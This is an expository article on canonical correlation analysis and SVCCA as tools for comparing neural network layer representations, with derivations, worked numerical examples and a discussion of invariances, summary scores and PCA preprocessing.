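# Canonical correlation analysis and SVCCA for comparing learned representations

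## Representations as matrices, and the problem of comparing them

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which the statistician Harold Hotelling published in 1936, relates two sets of measurements taken on the same cases. It builds a weighted sum of the measurements in each set, with weights chosen so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs of sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Since 2017, machine learning researchers have used CCA to compare what different neural networks learn. They often use a variant called singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues introduced in *SVCCA* (2017). It discards the directions in which each set of measurements varies least, then runs CCA on the rest.

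A high score from either method means that some linear recombination brings the two representations into agreement, though they may not have agreed beforehand. With few inputs and many neurons, the search for such a recombination will find strong correlations even between unrelated representations.

### A layer as a table of numbers

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron turns the numbers it receives into one number, its activation. A layer with 512 neurons produces 512 activations for one photograph, so 10,000 photographs give a table with 10,000 rows and 512 columns. This table is the layer's activation matrix, with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each of p neurons. It records the layer's representation, which is what the layer computes over those inputs.

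A list of a neuron's responses to every possible input would describe it completely, but it would be impossible to compile, and most of the inputs would be random noise. Raghu and colleagues therefore define a neuron's representation as its responses to a finite set of inputs drawn from the training or validation data. Comparisons depend on which inputs are used, so two layers that have similar representations on photographs might well have different ones on X-rays.

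Convolutional layers, common in networks for images, apply each small filter at every position of a grid, so each filter (or channel) produces a grid of activations per image. Raghu and colleagues arrange these activations into a matrix in two ways. To compare the same layer in two networks, they use one column per channel and one row per position in each image. To compare different layers, whose positions do not correspond, they use one column for every channel at every position and one row per image. For a first layer with 96 channels on a 55 by 55 grid, the first layout has 96 columns and 3,025 rows per image, and the second has 290,400 columns and one row per image.

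### Two ways to read the table

The p numbers in each row are the coordinates of one input in a p-dimensional activation space, so the whole matrix is a cloud of n points. Inputs that produce similar activations lie close together.

Each column holds one neuron's outputs across all the inputs, called its activation vector. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with SVCCA* (Raghu, 2017) gives the example of 50 images, for which a neuron's activation vector has 50 numbers. With n inputs, a layer of p neurons is a set of p vectors in n-dimensional space. All the weighted sums of these vectors form a flat region, the subspace that the layer spans, just as two arrows pointing in different directions on a desk span the plane of the desktop.

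Reading the matrices by column lets us compare layers of different widths. A layer of 96 neurons and a layer of 256 have activation spaces of different dimensions, so their point clouds cannot be overlaid. But every column has length n, so the columns of each layer span a subspace of the same n-dimensional space, and we can compare the positions of the two subspaces.

Here are three invented layers, A, B and C, with two neurons each and four inputs.

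| Input | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −10 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 10 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 | −10 |

Every column sums to zero. Real activations rarely do, so researchers first centre each column by subtracting its mean.

All such comparisons require both matrices to come from the same inputs in the same order. The rows are the only link between the two networks, since the same picture produced row 3 of both matrices. If we swap the first two rows of B but not of A, the two layers no longer span the same plane, though neither network has changed. The order of the columns does not matter.

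### Correlation, principal components and the SVD

The covariance of two centred columns is the average of their entry-by-entry products. For A1 and B1 this is (2 + 0 + 0 + 2)/4 = 1. If we plot one neuron's activation against the other's, with one dot per input, positive covariance means the dots tend to rise from left to right. Covariance depends on units, so multiplying B1 by 100 also multiplies the covariance by 100, even though the pattern stays the same.

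Correlation removes the units by dividing the covariance by both standard deviations, which gives a number between −1 and 1. If the two variables are drawn as arrows from the same point, their correlation is the cosine of the angle between them. Arrows at right angles have correlation 0, and arrows pointing the same way have correlation 1. The angle between A1 and B1 is 45 degrees, so their correlation is 0.71.

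Principal components come from reading the matrix by rows, as a cloud of points. If the cloud is shaped like a tilted rugby ball, the first principal component runs along its long axis, where the points spread most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the earlier ones. In layer C the cloud is ten times as long along neuron C2 as in the other direction, so the first component is C2, with just over 99 percent of the variance.

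The singular value decomposition (SVD) factors any matrix X as USVᵀ, which can be pictured as a rotation, a stretch along fixed axes, and another rotation. For a centred activation matrix, the columns of V are the directions of the principal components in activation space. The diagonal entries of S are the singular values, and the square of each, divided by n, is the variance of the corresponding component. Each column of U contains one component's values over the n inputs, scaled to length one. The columns of U with non-zero singular values span the same subspace as the neurons. SVCCA keeps only the leading components, usually enough to cover 99 percent of the variance. This rule would reduce layer C to a single direction.

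### Why neurons do not pair off

Two layers generally can't be compared by matching their neurons column by column, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Training starts from random weights, so a detector for vertical edges may end up in column 17 of one network and column 80 of another, or in no single column. Layers can also differ in width, both between architectures and within a single network, which leaves some neurons without a counterpart.

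In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tried to match neurons that appear in a different order in different networks. They trained four networks of one design, adapted from the image classifier AlexNet, on the ImageNet photograph collection, each from a different random start. The networks reached similar accuracies, between 58.65 and 58.84 percent. For each neuron in one network, Li and colleagues then looked for the neuron in the same layer of another network that correlated with it most strongly over the validation images. Many neurons had near-perfect counterparts, but the share without any partner above a correlation of 0.5 was 17 percent in the first convolutional layer, 37 in the second, 63 in the third, 92 in the fourth and 75 in the fifth. Using mutual information instead of correlation, which also picks up non-linear dependence, gave much the same matches.

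A neuron may have no good match in another network because the networks learned different things, or because they divided the same thing among their neurons differently. Li and colleagues imagine one network using six neurons for faces and another using five, so a one-to-one pairing matches the sixth with an almost unrelated neuron. The problem is starker in the invented layers, where B1 is A1 + A2 and B2 is A1 − A2. Every neuron in A has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with every neuron in B, and no pairing is better than any other.

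To test the second explanation, Li and colleagues predicted each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. In the first layer, predictions used an average of 4.7 neurons and had an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 without the penalty. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 neurons was enough. In the three deeper layers, predictions were poor even without the penalty, for reasons the researchers could not fully explain. They concluded that networks share subspaces without sharing the individual neurons that span them. There is good evidence for this in the first two layers, but little in the deeper ones.

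Raghu and colleagues started from the same idea but compared directions instead of individual neurons. They trained two small networks on a toy problem with one input and four outputs. The most active neurons in the two networks looked quite different when plotted over the data set, but the leading directions that SVCCA extracted from each were almost identical, apart from an occasional flip of sign. This resemblance appeared only after SVCCA had chosen the directions, and it is hard to know how much to read into it.

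### Turning and stretching

Multiplying A's activation matrix by a particular 2 by 2 matrix gives B's. In general, a change of coordinates in a layer replaces the activation matrix X with XM for some p by p matrix M. Two classes of M matter here.

An orthogonal transformation is a rotation or a reflection, represented by a matrix M for which MᵀM is the identity matrix. It preserves the distances between points, just as turning a globe leaves the distances between cities unchanged. Reordering the neurons is a special case of an orthogonal transformation. Going from A to B combines a reflection with an enlargement by a factor of about 1.41, so every distance between inputs grows by that factor and the cloud of points keeps its shape.

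An invertible linear transformation is any matrix M whose effect another matrix can undo. Stretching or skewing a drawing on a rubber sheet is invertible because the sheet can be pulled back into shape, whereas flattening the drawing onto a line loses information for good. The step from A to C is invertible. In A, input 1 is 2 units from both input 2 and input 3. In C, it is still 2 units from input 3 but 20 from input 2. The neighbourhoods have changed, but the columns of A, B and C all span the same plane in four-dimensional space. Because CCA depends only on that plane, it scores any two of the three layers as a perfect match.

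### From Jordan's angles to SVCCA

Camille Jordan's *Essai sur la géométrie à n dimensions* (1875) introduced angles between subspaces well before canonical correlation analysis was developed. Two planes in a high-dimensional space need more than one angle to describe their relative position. The first is the smallest angle between a line in one plane and a line in the other. The second is the smallest angle between lines perpendicular to the first pair, and the process continues in the same way for higher-dimensional subspaces.

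Hotelling (1936), in *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates*, came to the same quantities from data. His examples were the wind at two places, the shots of marksmen firing side by side, and mental test scores set against bodily measurements of the same people. He wanted measures of relation that don't change under any linear remixing within each set. For example, shoulder height and the distance from shoulder to crown hold the same information as shoulder height and full stature, so the answer shouldn't depend on which pair was recorded. He showed that the canonical correlations, and quantities computed from them, are the only ones that stay unchanged in this way. He also described them geometrically. A variable observed N times is a point in N-dimensional space, each set of variables determines a flat space through the origin, and the canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles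 between the two flat spaces.

The popularity of canonical correlation analysis (CCA) peaked between the late 1970s and the mid-1980s and later revived in brain imaging, according to *Permutation inference for canonical correlation analysis* (Winkler, Renaud and colleagues, 2020). Imaging researchers first applied CCA to time series from brain scanners, then used it to link scans with behaviour, symptoms and lifestyle. *A technical review of canonical correlation analysis for neuroscience applications* (Zhuang, Yang and Cordes, 2020) counted 160 neuroscience studies that used CCA or one of its variants.

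Some neuroscientists applied the same tools to populations of neurons. *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors* reports that, in monkeys, the subspaces of motor cortex activity aligned much better across tasks than the subspaces of muscle activity did. In *A neural network that finds a naturalistic solution for the production of muscle activity*, Sussillo, Churchland and colleagues (2015) trained networks to reproduce the muscle activity of reaching monkeys. Raghu and colleagues cite this work as a precedent for applying CCA to modelled and measured brain activity, but by their account nobody had yet used CCA to compare the representations of deep networks with one another.

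### When are two representations the same?

Hotelling would count two representations as the same when an invertible linear transformation maps one onto the other. Raghu and colleagues agree, and for networks there is an additional argument. The next layer usually multiplies a layer's output directly by its own weights. If we replace the activations X with XM, for an invertible matrix M, and the next layer's weights W with M⁻¹W, the product is still XW and the network behaves exactly as before. By this standard, A, B and C are the same representation.

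Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, think this treats too many representations as the same. They would ignore only orthogonal transformations and uniform rescaling, which makes A and B the same and C different. One reason is that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, learns fastest along the directions of largest variance, so stretching a layer's activations changes what later layers will learn. Another is that networks trained from different random starts develop similar large principal components, and so similar distances between inputs. How much a layer's activations vary along each direction is therefore a product of training, whereas the choice between stature and shoulder height was only a choice of how to record the data. The argument from the next layer's weights is still correct, but it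 concerns what a finished network computes, and Kornblith and colleagues also care about how the network came to compute it.

It is debatable whether a similarity measure should ignore even rotations. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes word representations in which each axis has a fixed meaning, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark", that a rotation would destroy. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) gives the example of shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way. This is an orthogonal transformation, so a measure that ignores such transformations is unaffected, but it destroys the spatial structure that a convolutional layer depends on. Conversely, deleting coordinates that carry only spurious information may do no harm, even though it is not invertible. Kornblith and colleagues call measuring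 similarity "an ill-defined problem" because it is unclear which aspects of a representation a measure should capture.

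## Canonical correlation analysis: what it maximises and how it is computed

One of Hotelling's examples of canonical correlation analysis (CCA) used schoolchildren's test scores. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, explain that each child had a speed score and a power score in both reading and arithmetic. Hotelling wanted to know what reading and arithmetic ability have in common, and he argued that comparing single scores could not show it. He combined the two scores in each subject into a weighted sum, chose the weights that made the two sums most correlated, and concluded that reading and arithmetic involve one common mental factor.

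### The objective

Let X and Y be the activation matrices of two layers on the same inputs, with p and q centred columns. A list of p weights, a, turns X into a single column Xa with one number per input, much like the output of an extra neuron that adds up the layer's activations. A list of q weights, b, does the same for Y. CCA chooses a and b to

maximise corr(Xa, Yb).

The two resulting columns are the first pair of canonical variables, and their correlation is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. Doubling all the weights leaves the correlation unchanged, so only their relative sizes matter. Reversing the sign of every weight in b turns a correlation of −0.9 into 0.9, so canonical correlations are never negative. For the same reason, matched directions from two networks may look like mirror images when plotted.

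Two layers may be correlated along more than one pair of directions, so CCA repeats the search. Each new Xa must be uncorrelated with every earlier Xa, and each new Yb with every earlier Yb. Without this restriction, the search would return the first pair again. The process stops when the narrower layer has no directions left, which gives as many pairs as that layer has neurons. Their correlations, ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ …, all lie between 0 and 1.

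*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives Hotelling's objective, unchanged, as one of the main measures for comparing foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks.

### From covariances to a singular value decomposition

The possible weights are infinite in number, but a few matrix operations find the best ones exactly. Three covariance matrices hold all the information that the search needs:

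- E = XᵀX/n, the covariances among the neurons of X
- F = YᵀY/n, the covariances among the neurons of Y
- K = XᵀY/n, the covariance of each neuron of X with each neuron of Y

The variance of Xa is aᵀEa, the variance of Yb is bᵀFb, and the covariance between them is aᵀKb. The objective is therefore

corr(Xa, Yb) = aᵀKb / √(aᵀEa · bᵀFb).

Since the scale of the weights is irrelevant, we can fix both variances at one and maximise aᵀKb alone. Hotelling did this with Lagrange multipliers, the standard calculus technique for maximising under a constraint. In the version that Karakasis and Saad derive, the best a satisfies

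E⁻¹KF⁻¹Kᵀa = ρ²a.

The vector a is an eigenvector of the matrix on the left, so the matrix scales it without changing its direction. The scaling factor, or eigenvalue, is the squared correlation. The equation is hard to interpret because it mixes the relations within each layer with the relations between the two layers.

To whiten X, we rotate its points so that the principal components lie along the axes, divide each component by its standard deviation, and rotate back. This multiplies X by E^(−1/2), the symmetric matrix that gives E⁻¹ when multiplied by itself, where E is the covariance matrix of X. Every whitened column has variance one and is uncorrelated with the others. We whiten Y in the same way with F^(−1/2), where F is the covariance matrix of Y.

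Whitening doesn't remove anything from the search, because every weighted sum of the original neurons is also a weighted sum of the whitened ones. If c = E^(1/2)a, then applying the weights c to the whitened X gives exactly Xa, and the variance of Xa is just the squared length of c. Writing d = F^(1/2)b for the other side, the problem becomes

maximise cᵀGd over c and d of length one, where G = E^(−1/2) K F^(−1/2).

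The matrix G, or whitened cross-covariance, contains the correlation of every whitened column of X with every whitened column of Y. We can write its SVD as a sum of simple pieces:

G = ρ₁c₁d₁ᵀ + ρ₂c₂d₂ᵀ + …

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are perpendicular vectors of length one, as are d₁, d₂ and so on, and the singular values ρ₁, ρ₂, … run from largest to smallest. For any choice of c and d,

cᵀGd = ρ₁(c·c₁)(d·d₁) + ρ₂(c·c₂)(d·d₂) + …

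By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute values of the products that multiply the singular values sum to at most one. The total is therefore at most ρ₁, and it equals ρ₁ when c = c₁ and d = d₁, so the largest singular value of G is the first canonical correlation.

For the second pair, the new Xa is uncorrelated with the first exactly when its c is perpendicular to c₁. The first term is then zero, and the largest possible value is ρ₂. The same reasoning applies to every later pair, so one SVD gives all the canonical correlations. Undoing the whitening gives the weights for the original neurons, a₁ = E^(−1/2)c₁ and b₁ = F^(−1/2)d₁.

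Each canonical variable correlates with its own partner and with no other canonical variable in either layer. Two layers of 512 neurons each have 262,144 pairwise correlations between them, which CCA replaces with 512 canonical correlations.

*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) applies this derivation to neural networks. *SCoCCA* (2026), which breaks multimodal representations down into concepts, starts from the same whitened matrix but finds k pairs together, choosing k perpendicular directions on each side to maximise the sum of their correlations. Both require E and F to be invertible, which fails if one neuron is an exact weighted sum of others. If a neuron is nearly such a sum, the computation becomes numerically unstable, which is one reason SVCCA has a compression step.

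### A worked example

Take three independent signals s, u and v, each with mean zero and variance one. Both networks encode s, but only the first encodes u and only the second encodes v. Each layer has two neurons:

X = (s + u, s − u) and Y = (s + v, s − v).

Eight inputs are enough to realise this exactly, one for each combination of signs.

| Input | s | u | v | X1 | X2 | Y1 | Y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
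| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 6 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Every neuron has variance 2, one unit from s and one from u or v. A neuron of X and a neuron of Y share only s, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is 1/2. All four pairs have this correlation, so matching individual neurons would put the agreement between the layers at 1/2 and give no reason to prefer one pairing over the other.

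Now apply CCA. The two neurons of X are uncorrelated with each other, because the covariance of s + u with s − u is 1 − 1 = 0. The matrix E is therefore 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, as is F, and whitening only has to divide every column by √2. All four entries of K are 1, so all four entries of G are 1/2:

| G | Y1 | Y2 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

This matrix equals 1 × c₁d₁ᵀ, with c₁ = d₁ = (1/√2, 1/√2), so it has rank one and the canonical correlations are 1 and 0.

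Undoing the whitening gives a₁ = (1/2, 1/2), so the first canonical variable of X is (s + u)/2 + (s − u)/2 = s. The same weights on Y also give s, so the first canonical correlation is 1. The second pair has weights (1/2, −1/2), which give u from X and v from Y, and u and v are independent. CCA therefore separates s, which the layers share, from u and v, which they don't, even though every neuron mixes s with u or v.

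### The QR recipe and the angles between subspaces

In practice, the canonical correlations can be computed without E^(−1/2), because any set of perpendicular, unit-length columns that spans the same subspace as X will do. QR decomposition produces such a set with little computation. It goes through the neurons in order, subtracts from each column the part that is a linear combination of the earlier columns, and scales the remainder to length one. This gives X = Q₁R₁, where Q₁ holds the new columns and R₁ holds the coefficients that rebuild X from them. With Y = Q₂R₂, the canonical correlations are the singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂.

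This works because the whitened X, divided by √n, also has perpendicular unit columns that span the same subspace as Q₁. Two such sets of columns differ only by a rotation or reflection, so Q₁ᵀQ₂ is G multiplied on each side by a rotation or reflection, which doesn't change the singular values. In the example, the columns of X are already perpendicular and have length 4, so dividing X by 4 gives Q₁. Dividing Y by 4 gives Q₂, and all four entries of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are again 0.5.

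A third method computes the SVDs of X and Y, then takes the singular values of U₁ᵀU₂, where U₁ and U₂ are the matrices of left singular vectors. *Conditional canonical correlation estimation based on covariates with random forests* (2020) compares this method, which needs three SVDs, with the QR method, which needs two QR decompositions and one SVD. A QR decomposition takes less computation than an SVD, so the QR method is usually faster. SVCCA has less to gain from the QR method because its compression step already computes the SVDs of X and Y.

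The QR form also gives CCA a geometric interpretation. Any unit vector in the subspace of X can be written as Q₁c, where c has length one, and any unit vector in the subspace of Y as Q₂d, where d has length one. Their dot product, cᵀQ₁ᵀQ₂d, is the cosine of the angle between them. Maximising the correlation therefore means finding the pair of unit vectors, one from each subspace, with the smallest angle between them. The canonical correlations are the cosines of Jordan's angles between the two subspaces. Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical methods for computing angles between linear subspaces*, developed accurate ways of computing these angles and gave canonical correlations as an important application.

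In the example, each neuron of X is at 60 degrees to each neuron of Y. The plane spanned by X's neurons meets the plane spanned by Y's neurons along one line, the direction of s. The planes are otherwise perpendicular, so the angles between them are 0 and 90 degrees. In general, the canonical variables with a correlation of exactly 1 span the intersection of the two subspaces.

Karakasis and Saad give an equivalent formulation in terms of distance. We choose D perpendicular unit columns from each subspace to minimise the total squared distance between paired columns. The minimum is 2D − 2(ρ₁ + … + ρ_D), which is 4 − 2 = 2 for the example with D = 2. Many sets of columns reach this minimum, because applying the same rotation to both sets leaves the total squared distance unchanged. Software that solves CCA this way therefore needs one more SVD to put the columns in order of correlation before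 individual pairs can be interpreted.

### Summarising the list as one number

To compare many layers, researchers usually reduce the canonical correlations to a single CCA score. The simplest choice is the largest correlation, ρ₁. It equals 1 whenever a linear combination of one layer's activations is perfectly correlated with a linear combination of the other's, even if the layers differ in every other way.

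Raghu and colleagues take the mean of the canonical correlations, dividing their sum by the width of the narrower layer (after compression, in SVCCA). They describe this mean as a multidimensional analogue of ordinary correlation. Morcos and colleagues subtract it from 1 to get a distance.

Kornblith and colleagues also report the mean of the squared correlations. If we whiten the narrower layer and predict each of its columns from the other layer by linear regression, this mean is the fraction of the variance that the predictions explain. Some statistical packages print the sum of the squared correlations as Pillai's trace.

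In the s, u, v example the largest correlation is 1, the mean is 0.5 and the mean square is 0.5. The last two coincide only because the correlations happen to be 0 and 1. Three cases with the same mean show how far the scores can diverge:

| Canonical correlations | Largest | Mean | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

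The last row would arise if Y held a noisy copy of each of two independent neurons in X, with three times as much noise variance as signal variance. The first row has the same mean, although there the layers share one direction perfectly and nothing else, rather than two directions weakly. A published score of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which summary it is, and preferably seeing all the correlations.

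The choice of denominator also matters. Suppose a third layer has one neuron, which computes s. Its only canonical correlation with X is 1, so all three summaries equal 1 even though X also encodes u. A mean of 1 shows only that the narrower layer's subspace lies inside the wider one's.

All three summaries also leave out how much of the layer's activity each canonical variable accounts for, so a direction that barely varies can affect the mean as much as a dominant one. To address this, Morcos and colleagues proposed projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which replaces the plain mean with one that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's original output.

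### What the correlations say about shared information

A canonical correlation measures how closely two weighted sums are correlated, but Karakasis and Saad also connect it to two definitions of what a pair of variables have in common, both from information theory in the 1970s. Peter Gács and János Körner counted only what can be computed exactly from either variable alone. Aaron Wyner instead looked for the smallest hidden factor that makes the two variables independent once we know it.

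The worked example satisfies both definitions. We can compute s exactly from either layer, and the layers are independent given s. Suppose that the second network receives only s + w, where w is noise with variance 9/16. Its neurons are s + w + v and s + w − v. The first canonical variables are s and s + w, and their correlation is 1/√(1 + 9/16) = 0.8. The second canonical correlation is still 0.

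If all the signals are normally distributed, the two definitions now give very different values. The layers have no non-constant function in common, so the Gács–Körner quantity is zero. Wyner's quantity depends only on the canonical correlations, and each ρ contributes ½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) bits, for a total of 1.58 bits here. Mutual information, which measures how much information one layer gives about the other, also depends only on the canonical correlations. Each ρ contributes −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits, for a total of 0.74 bits here. Both Wyner's quantity and mutual information grow without limit as ρ approaches 1.

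Francis Bach and Michael Jordan gave CCA a statistical model in which a shared hidden vector produces both data sets, each through its own linear map and with its own added noise. If the hidden vector and the noise are normally distributed, the best-fitting version of the model uses the canonical directions. CCA can therefore estimate a common cause of the two data sets, provided the model is right.

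Karakasis and Saad present a theorem by Mohamed Ibrahim and Nicholas Sidiropoulos that, without noise, CCA recovers the shared signals if they and the private signals of both sides are linearly independent and the mixing on each side preserves all of that side's signals. The example meets these conditions. If the private signals u and v were the same, CCA would count them as shared, and both canonical correlations would be 1. CCA cannot distinguish a signal that matters to the researcher from any other signal that both layers happen to carry.

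### Why recombining the neurons changes nothing

CCA gives the same canonical correlations after any invertible linear transformation of either layer. If X is replaced with XM, where M is an invertible p by p matrix, a weighted sum of the new neurons is (XM)a = X(Ma), which is a weighted sum of the old neurons with weights Ma. Since M is invertible, every list of old weights equals Ma for some a, so the new layer offers exactly the same weighted sums as the old one. The best correlation is therefore the same, and so is each later one, because the rule that new pairs must be uncorrelated with earlier pairs depends only on the sums. The same argument applies to Y. Adding a constant to a neuron also has no effect, since centring removes it.

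The matrix form also shows that the canonical correlations don't change when X and Y are replaced with XM and YN, for invertible M and N. The covariances become MᵀEM, NᵀFN and MᵀKN, and the whitened cross-covariance becomes OᵀGP, where O = E^(1/2)M(MᵀEM)^(−1/2) and P = F^(1/2)N(NᵀFN)^(−1/2). Since OᵀO = I, O is orthogonal, and so is P by the same argument. Multiplying G by orthogonal matrices doesn't change its singular values, which are the canonical correlations.

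The example can serve as a check. If we keep the first neuron of X and replace the second with the first plus ten times the second, X becomes (s + u, 11s − 9u). The new second neuron correlates at 0.55 with both neurons of Y, up from 0.5, so the change affects the result of a neuron-by-neuron comparison. But 9 times the first neuron plus the second is 20s, so a weighted sum still recovers s perfectly, and the canonical correlations are still 1 and 0.

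Kornblith and colleagues give a shorter argument for the same property. The SVD splits any matrix into rotations and a stretch along the axes, so a measure that is unchanged by rotations and by rescaling individual neurons must be unchanged by every invertible linear transformation. They add that any measure unchanged by rotations gains this property if we first replace each layer's columns with perpendicular unit columns. With this step, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities between inputs in two layers, equals the mean-square CCA score up to a factor that depends on the layers' widths. The main difference between the two measures is that only CCA whitens the layers.

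Kornblith and colleagues credit Raghu and colleagues with the argument that the next layer's weights can absorb such a change. In their own paper, Raghu and colleagues emphasise a more practical benefit, that the invariance allows comparisons between layers with no natural alignment, such as those of different architectures. Morcos and colleagues, including Raghu, base the argument on the fact that a layer's output typically goes through an affine transformation (a linear one plus a constant) before the network uses it further.

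If we record activations just before a non-linear step that acts on each neuron separately, such as one that sets negative values to zero, no change in the later weights can undo a mixing of the neurons. The reasoning holds for activations that feed straight into a full matrix of weights. Researchers who record activations at another point need a separate reason for ignoring how the neurons are mixed.

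### Relations that CCA misses

CCA considers only weighted sums, so it can miss a nonlinear relation even when one layer completely determines the other. If a neuron in X takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on five inputs, and a neuron in Y computes the square, giving 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, their correlation is zero. If X has two independent neurons that are each 1 or −1 at random, and Y has one neuron that computes their product, the canonical correlation is also zero. Networks often compute nonlinear functions like these, so a low score between an early layer and a late one does not show that the late layer has discarded what the early layer encoded.

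*A kernel method for canonical correlation analysis* makes the same point about small correlations in general. A small correlation may mean that the two sets of variables are almost unrelated, in which case no method will help, or that they have a strong non-linear relation. The highest correlation we can reach using arbitrary functions of the two sides is called the maximal correlation, which statisticians studied long before kernel methods. CCA solves the same problem but allows only linear functions. Karakasis and Saad note that this restriction makes no difference for two variables with a joint normal distribution, since no pair of functions correlates more strongly than the variables themselves. However, neural activations need not be normally distributed, and in networks that set negative values to zero they often are not.

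Kernel CCA allows non-linear functions by mapping each layer's activations into a much larger space of features and running CCA there. It doesn't need to compute the features explicitly, because the calculation uses only the similarity between each pair of inputs, which a kernel function computes. Pei Ling Lai and Colin Fyfe published a first version in 2000, and Shotaro Akaho proposed the current form in 2001. An earlier neural network approach had been slow and tended to get stuck in poor solutions. In 2013, Galen Andrew and colleagues used neural networks again in deep CCA, which trains one network for each of the two datasets so that their outputs correlate as strongly as possible.

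This flexibility can produce spurious correlations. *A Tutorial on Canonical Correlation Methods* (2017) shows that, without any constraint, the canonical correlations from kernel CCA all equal one whenever the matrices of similarities between inputs are invertible. In that case, the method has one adjustable weight per input on each side, which is enough to produce any column of n numbers, so both sides can produce the same column regardless of the data. Users therefore add a penalty on large weights, and must choose its strength along with the kernel and its width. Deep CCA has a similar problem, because a sufficiently flexible network can also create agreement that was not in the data. Linear CCA has the same problem when there are few inputs and many neurons.

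Too much flexibility is also a problem when comparing layers, even with unlimited data. Kornblith and colleagues give the example of mutual information, which is unchanged by any invertible transformation, linear or not. Some networks are fully invertible, meaning that we can reconstruct the input exactly from any layer. In such a network, the mutual information between any two layers equals the total information in the input, so the first and last layers appear as similar as two neighbouring ones. Any measure that ignores all invertible transformations will miss how such a network reorganises information between layers.

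## Why the data are first reduced with PCA or SVD

Researchers who compare network layers with CCA usually first replace each raw activation matrix with its leading principal components. They do this because whitening is unstable along directions that barely vary, because many of those directions may be noise, and because CCA finds less correlation by chance when it has fewer columns to combine. A cut-off that solves one of these problems may not solve the others.

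### Whitening divides by small variances

If a principal component has a standard deviation of 0.0001, whitening multiplies it by 10,000, along with any error it contains. The usual measure of this danger is the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. A matrix with a large condition number is ill-conditioned, and Kornblith and colleagues warn that small perturbations of such a matrix can change the CCA result considerably.

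Suppose one neuron outputs s and another outputs s + 0.0001t, where s and t are independent signals with variance one. The sum of the two outputs carries s and their difference carries t. Storing the activations as 16-bit floating-point numbers rounds values between 1 and 2 to roughly the nearest thousandth, and this rounding error is usually larger than 0.0001t. The difference between the stored outputs is therefore mostly rounding error. Whitening scales this error up to variance one, so it counts as much as s in the mean of the canonical correlations.

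Layers often contain neurons that nearly duplicate one another, which makes CCA unreliable, especially when data are scarce. *Comparison of Canonical Correlation and Partial Least Squares analyses* (2021) tested CCA against partial least squares, a related method that maximises covariance instead of correlation and so never divides by the variances. On data with strongly correlated columns, CCA's results were much less reproducible than those of partial least squares with 250 and 500 samples. With 50 samples or fewer, CCA could not run because some columns were exact linear combinations of others.

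### Low-variance directions may be noise

Even with perfect arithmetic, a direction that barely varies may be unrelated to what the network has learned. Raghu and colleagues say that many low-variance directions in neural networks are primarily noise, and that cutting these directions also removes neurons that always output zero.

The evidence that low-variance directions are dispensable is indirect. Raghu and colleagues showed that a trained network could do without most of the directions in a layer, but they ranked the directions with SVCCA, not by variance alone. Morcos and colleagues found that many canonical correlations between a layer and its final state were still changing after the network's accuracy had levelled off, and they interpreted the unsettled directions as noise. They too sorted directions by correlation. Both results suggest that much of a layer's activity is dispensable,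 but neither establishes that this is the activity with the least variance.

### Fewer columns leave less room for chance

CCA searches through every weighted sum of the columns, so adding columns makes a meaningless match more likely. *Finding the needle in high-dimensional haystack* (2018), a tutorial on CCA for brain imaging, explains that canonical correlations tend to rise with the number of variables. It therefore warns against treating a higher correlation as evidence of a better CCA model when the models use different numbers of variables. For small data sets, it recommends PCA before CCA.

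According to *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (2016), if the two sets together have more columns than there are samples, some canonical correlations equal one whatever the data. Cutting columns helps here whether or not the discarded directions are noise, because the effect depends on the number of columns relative to the number of samples.

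### The SVCCA algorithm

SVCCA takes two activation matrices X and Y, recorded on the same n inputs, and proceeds as follows.

1. Centre every column of both matrices.
2. Compute the SVD of each, X = USVᵀ and likewise for Y.
3. In each layer, keep the smallest number of leading directions that together explain 99 percent of the variance. Call these numbers k for X and m for Y.
4. Run CCA on the k columns from X and the m columns from Y.
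5. Average the canonical correlations, dividing their sum by the smaller of k and m.

Step 2 already gives perpendicular columns of length one, so step 4 needs only one more SVD, of a k by m matrix, which may be fairly small even for layers with thousands of neurons.
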